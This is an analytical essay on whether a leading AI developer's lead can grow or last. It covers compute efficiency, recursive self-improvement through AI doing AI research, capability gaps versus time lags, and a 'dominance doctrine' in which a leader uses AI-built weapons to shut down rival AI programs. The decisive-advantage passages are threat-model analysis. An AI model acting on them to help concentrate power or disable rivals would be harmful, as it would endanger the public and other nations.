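A developer could also stay ahead by using its compute better than anyone else. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such advantages in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this formula to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro:

log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

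The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute multiplies that ratio by 2.2. The "period" term covers improvements that all developers share, and the "company" term covers what one company consistently does better. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company methods 0.3, but GPT-4.5's unusually poor use of its compute subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

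This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the figure comes from comparing two models, and the sample leaves out reasoning models, which led the real frontier from September 2024. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute mattered less but was still the largest factor. The compute figures for many closed models are also outsiders' estimates, though the result held when the researchers removed those models.

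The comparison also doesn't show what separates rivals at a given time. Compute explains most of the improvement between the two models because it grew about 5,000-fold. Two rivals on the same day may differ in compute by only a factor of two, and a small advantage in method could then decide which is ahead.

The company terms are more relevant, and imply that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and China's Alibaba about seven times. But the estimate for OpenAI is so uncertain that its advantage over small developers could be zero. The data therefore give little reason to think that OpenAI had a secret that Alibaba lacked.

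Differences in method are much larger among smaller models, where some companies needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Even within one company, models varied in efficiency by a factor of about 40. Some of these differences may not come from secret knowledge, because the estimated company effect also includes the benefit of using a stronger model as a teacher. A follower that distills the leader's model would therefore appear to have secret methods of its own.

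Scale and methods may also be harder to separate than the formula assumes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without well-known improvements from the previous decade. Most of the improvements saved little compute, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved much more. It needed about an eighth of the compute used by the design it replaced to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

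The transformer's efficiency advantage over the older design grew with model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer was about 350 times as efficient. They extrapolated this figure a very long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters, and better settings for the older design might shrink the difference.

If other improvements behave like this, a large developer gains more than a small one from the same published idea. The large developer may also be the only one to recognize the idea's value, because a method that works very well at large scale can look mediocre in a small experiment.

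A new method that works better at larger scale would widen the capability gap more than the time lag. Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the method helps the leader twice as much because of its larger scale. The leader's advantage in effective compute then doubles from 10 times to 20 times. But the follower's compute is growing too, so it soon reaches the scale where it gets the same benefit. If compute grows fivefold a year and other improvements triple its effect each year, the lag rises only from about 10 months to 11.

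### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

Some people expect the largest leads to come from AI systems that do AI research. The leader's better models would help it build still better ones, so a small lead would widen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes, without endorsing, the claim that once AI does most of the research, any gap in capability "could only grow over time".

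This can be true of the gap while the time lag stays the same. If capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*)

A leader's advantage in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same, so tracking only the lag would miss the change. If capability doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead is twice as capable as the follower. If capability starts doubling every month and the lag is still four months, the leader is 16 times as capable.

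Faster research doesn't by itself make the follower's lag longer. When the follower's models become as good as the leader's once were, they help its research just as much, so it goes through the same acceleration a few months later. The lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress. This could happen, for example, if the follower has less compute and doesn't make up for it by copying the leader.

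Suppose both sides start with equal capability. The leader takes 12 months to double its capability, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. The follower takes 25% longer for each doubling.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Time lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 21 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

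The lag grows by a fifth of a month each month. The ratio rises from 2.3 to 4 in the last six weeks.

A follower may also be able to use the leader's models for its own research. If it pays for the best coding agent on the market, it gets better help than it would from its own models. This could cancel the leader's advantage, unless the leader keeps its best models for itself or has far more compute to run them.

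### Whether AI research is feeding on itself yet

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

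Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they progress. Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling of its pace. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose 12.5 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, or 15 points a year, only slightly more than the earlier trend of 14.

Better models raise research effort, research makes the algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the models better. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or compute. They estimate each step using Epoch AI's index.

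An increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by about the same percentage. Multiplying efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so a 1% improvement adds about 0.065 points. One additional point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% to produce another.

The best evidence on how much productivity has increased is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with early 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. Anthropic's models had since gained about 16 points, so productivity grew by ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

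At 9%, each point of progress leads to a bit more than half a point later, then about a third of a point, and so on, until the effect dies out at a total of between two and two and a half points. At 15% or more, it would never die out.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and engineers' work is only part of research. In a survey by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain would be only 2–4% per point.

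But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent rate would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger and don't rule out progress becoming self-sustaining soon.

They also describe ways an acceleration could stall. AI may improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other process costs as much as before. A leader that made this improvement first would advance quickly for a while, but followers could then catch up while the second process held it back.

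The need to run experiments is another likely obstacle. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and other work besides the final training runs. Even a thousand brilliant AIs doing research would have to wait for experimental results. Research by AI would then favor whoever has the most compute, so it is a more promising way for the leading American companies to extend their lead as a group than for any one of them to pull ahead of the others.

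AI progress might also speed up only in subjects where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. The leader could then pull far ahead on tests of these skills without gaining much in medicine or manufacturing.

Forecasters disagree about how likely a large acceleration is. In a 2025 study by METR, the median expert put a 20% chance on a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record put it at 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

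### From a small lead to a decisive one

A decisive strategic advantage requires more than a lead in AI research. In what Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", the leader first uses AI to make its lead in AI insurmountable. It then uses AI to invent and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms or missile defenses that make nuclear retaliation unlikely to succeed. Finally, it uses these weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down every other AI program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI does research fast enough.

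Nick Bostrom approached the question in *Superintelligence* (2014) by looking at how far ahead the winners of earlier races were. His table of races in weapons and space includes these:

| Technology | First | Second | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
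| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

Nine months understates the American lead on the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage bomb like the American one until 1955.

Bostrom compares such lags between projects with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second began, but if it took many years, several projects would be going through it at the same time. With the lags of 2026, the American leaders would have a chance of finishing before China if the transition took less than about six months. One American company could be sure of finishing before the others only if the transition took a few weeks at most.

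The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a gradual transition could also produce a decisive advantage, because the same lead in years gives a bigger advantage when technology advances faster. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would equal a 30-year lead at the old pace, and an air force from 1945 would have had little chance against one from 1975.

This assumes that the lead stays at three years. If followers also learned, copied and built ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to less than four months, which would be worth three years of progress at the old pace. So Kokotajlo's argument holds only if something speeds up the leader's research but not the follower's imitation. Research by AI systems that the leader keeps secret might do this.

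### Why a lead might not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether winning a race to human-level AI would let a country dominate the rest. They point out that AI able to defeat a country with today's technology might not defeat one with only slightly less advanced AI. If capability rises in 30 steps, the leader at step 30 might easily overpower a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. No one knows how large the advantage would need to be, and it could be much larger than any lead so far.

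The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it didn't dominate the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and it chose not to use them again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar argument by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends largely on having many of the important weapons. An AI system can design a better drone in an afternoon, but people still have to build it in large numbers. Until robots do this work, followers may have more time to catch up than a comparison of AI models suggests.

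Theft could also erase the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where only the highest level would stop a determined and well-funded government. They doubt the companies could reach the top levels within months.

Stealing a model doesn't provide the compute to run it. If China stole the best American model but had a sixteenth of the compute, it could run only about a sixteenth as many copies. That would matter little for designing one weapon, which a few copies might manage, but much more if AI systems do the research, because the United States would have 16 times as many researchers of the same quality. The theft would close the gap in capability at once, but the gap could then reopen.

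A rival that expects to lose might sabotage the leader's data centers or even bomb them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either could halt a program almost immediately. This check on the leader is plausible but not very comforting, because a government close to a decisive advantage might lose it through a war. It also requires the rival to know how close the leader is.

Progress could also get harder as the leader advances. If each improvement takes much more compute than the last, followers can come close for a fraction of what the leader spends. The falling cost of matching older models supports this argument for AI so far. The argument would fail if AI kept finding better algorithms fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether it could.

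None of these objections rules out a decisive advantage, but together they suggest that the leader would need several things at once: very fast progress, good security, a way to turn AI into physical power, and rivals who don't react in time.

### Keeping the best models private

A leader can keep followers from copying its best model by not releasing it. Companies already do this for a few months at a time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview.

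Keeping an AI model private stops rivals from distilling it or using it in their own research. In the simple version of Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion would eventually double the follower's lag from six months to 12, but only half of the increase would come in the first ten months. A company that withholds one AI model for a few months would therefore gain little.

Keeping a model private also does little to protect a lead if only one company does it. When several American companies have models of similar quality, a follower can distill whichever one is for sale. Some knowledge gets out anyway, as DeepSeek showed by quickly releasing a rival to OpenAI's o1.

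The main cost of keeping models private is lost income. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI. Without customers, it would have to raise all of that from investors, who would have to trust that a product they couldn't see in use was valuable. Google could fund private models from its other businesses for longer, and a government could pay for them indefinitely.

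A company that stopped serving customers would also free some compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half to run models, mainly for customers. Moving the second half to research would double its research compute, which equals about three months of progress at a growth rate of 15-fold a year. This gain would come only once, and the company would then struggle to pay for next year's chips.

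A company can get some of the benefit of secrecy and still earn revenue by selling a smaller model and keeping the larger one for research, or by selling its best model only to customers it trusts. It should sell a model whose greatest value is in answering customers' questions, but it has more reason to keep one private if the model is most valuable for building the next, because every sale helps a rival build its own next model. Strong feedback from AI research would therefore also encourage secrecy, which would make the lag more likely to grow.

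### What one could observe

These accounts of what might make a lead last or disappear make different predictions about the next few years.

| If this is the main influence on leads | One should see |
|---|---|
| Compute | China's lag grows in 2027 and 2028 if its share of compute keeps falling |
| Secret methods | A company with no more compute than its rivals stays clearly ahead for well over eight months |
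| AI that does research | Progress speeds up even when compute and staff grow no faster, and followers take longer than the leader did to cover the same ground |
| Copying | China's lag stays at about four to eight months, and grows when leaders withhold models or block distillation |

The predictions about compute and copying will be hard to test separately, because the American government is restricting chips and distillation at the same time. If China's lag grows in 2027, supporters of each explanation will cite that as evidence. A better test would be a follower that lost access to only one of the two, such as a Chinese company with plenty of chips in a foreign data center but no access to American models.

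In a 2023 pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By November 2026 there was little sign of this, since first place was still passing from one company to another.

If the leaders keep their best models private, public tests will miss the most important changes. Two companies' public models could perform equally well while one company had a much better private model. Outsiders would then need information from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If a company pulled ahead through AI research, its lead would probably show up in these figures before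 it showed up in a released model.

A decisive advantage should also have effects outside AI, such as a sudden lead in cyberattacks, weapons or industrial production. By the time these were obvious, rivals might be unable to respond, so the less certain earlier signs are more useful, especially a rise in research productivity of more than about 15% for each point on Epoch AI's index.
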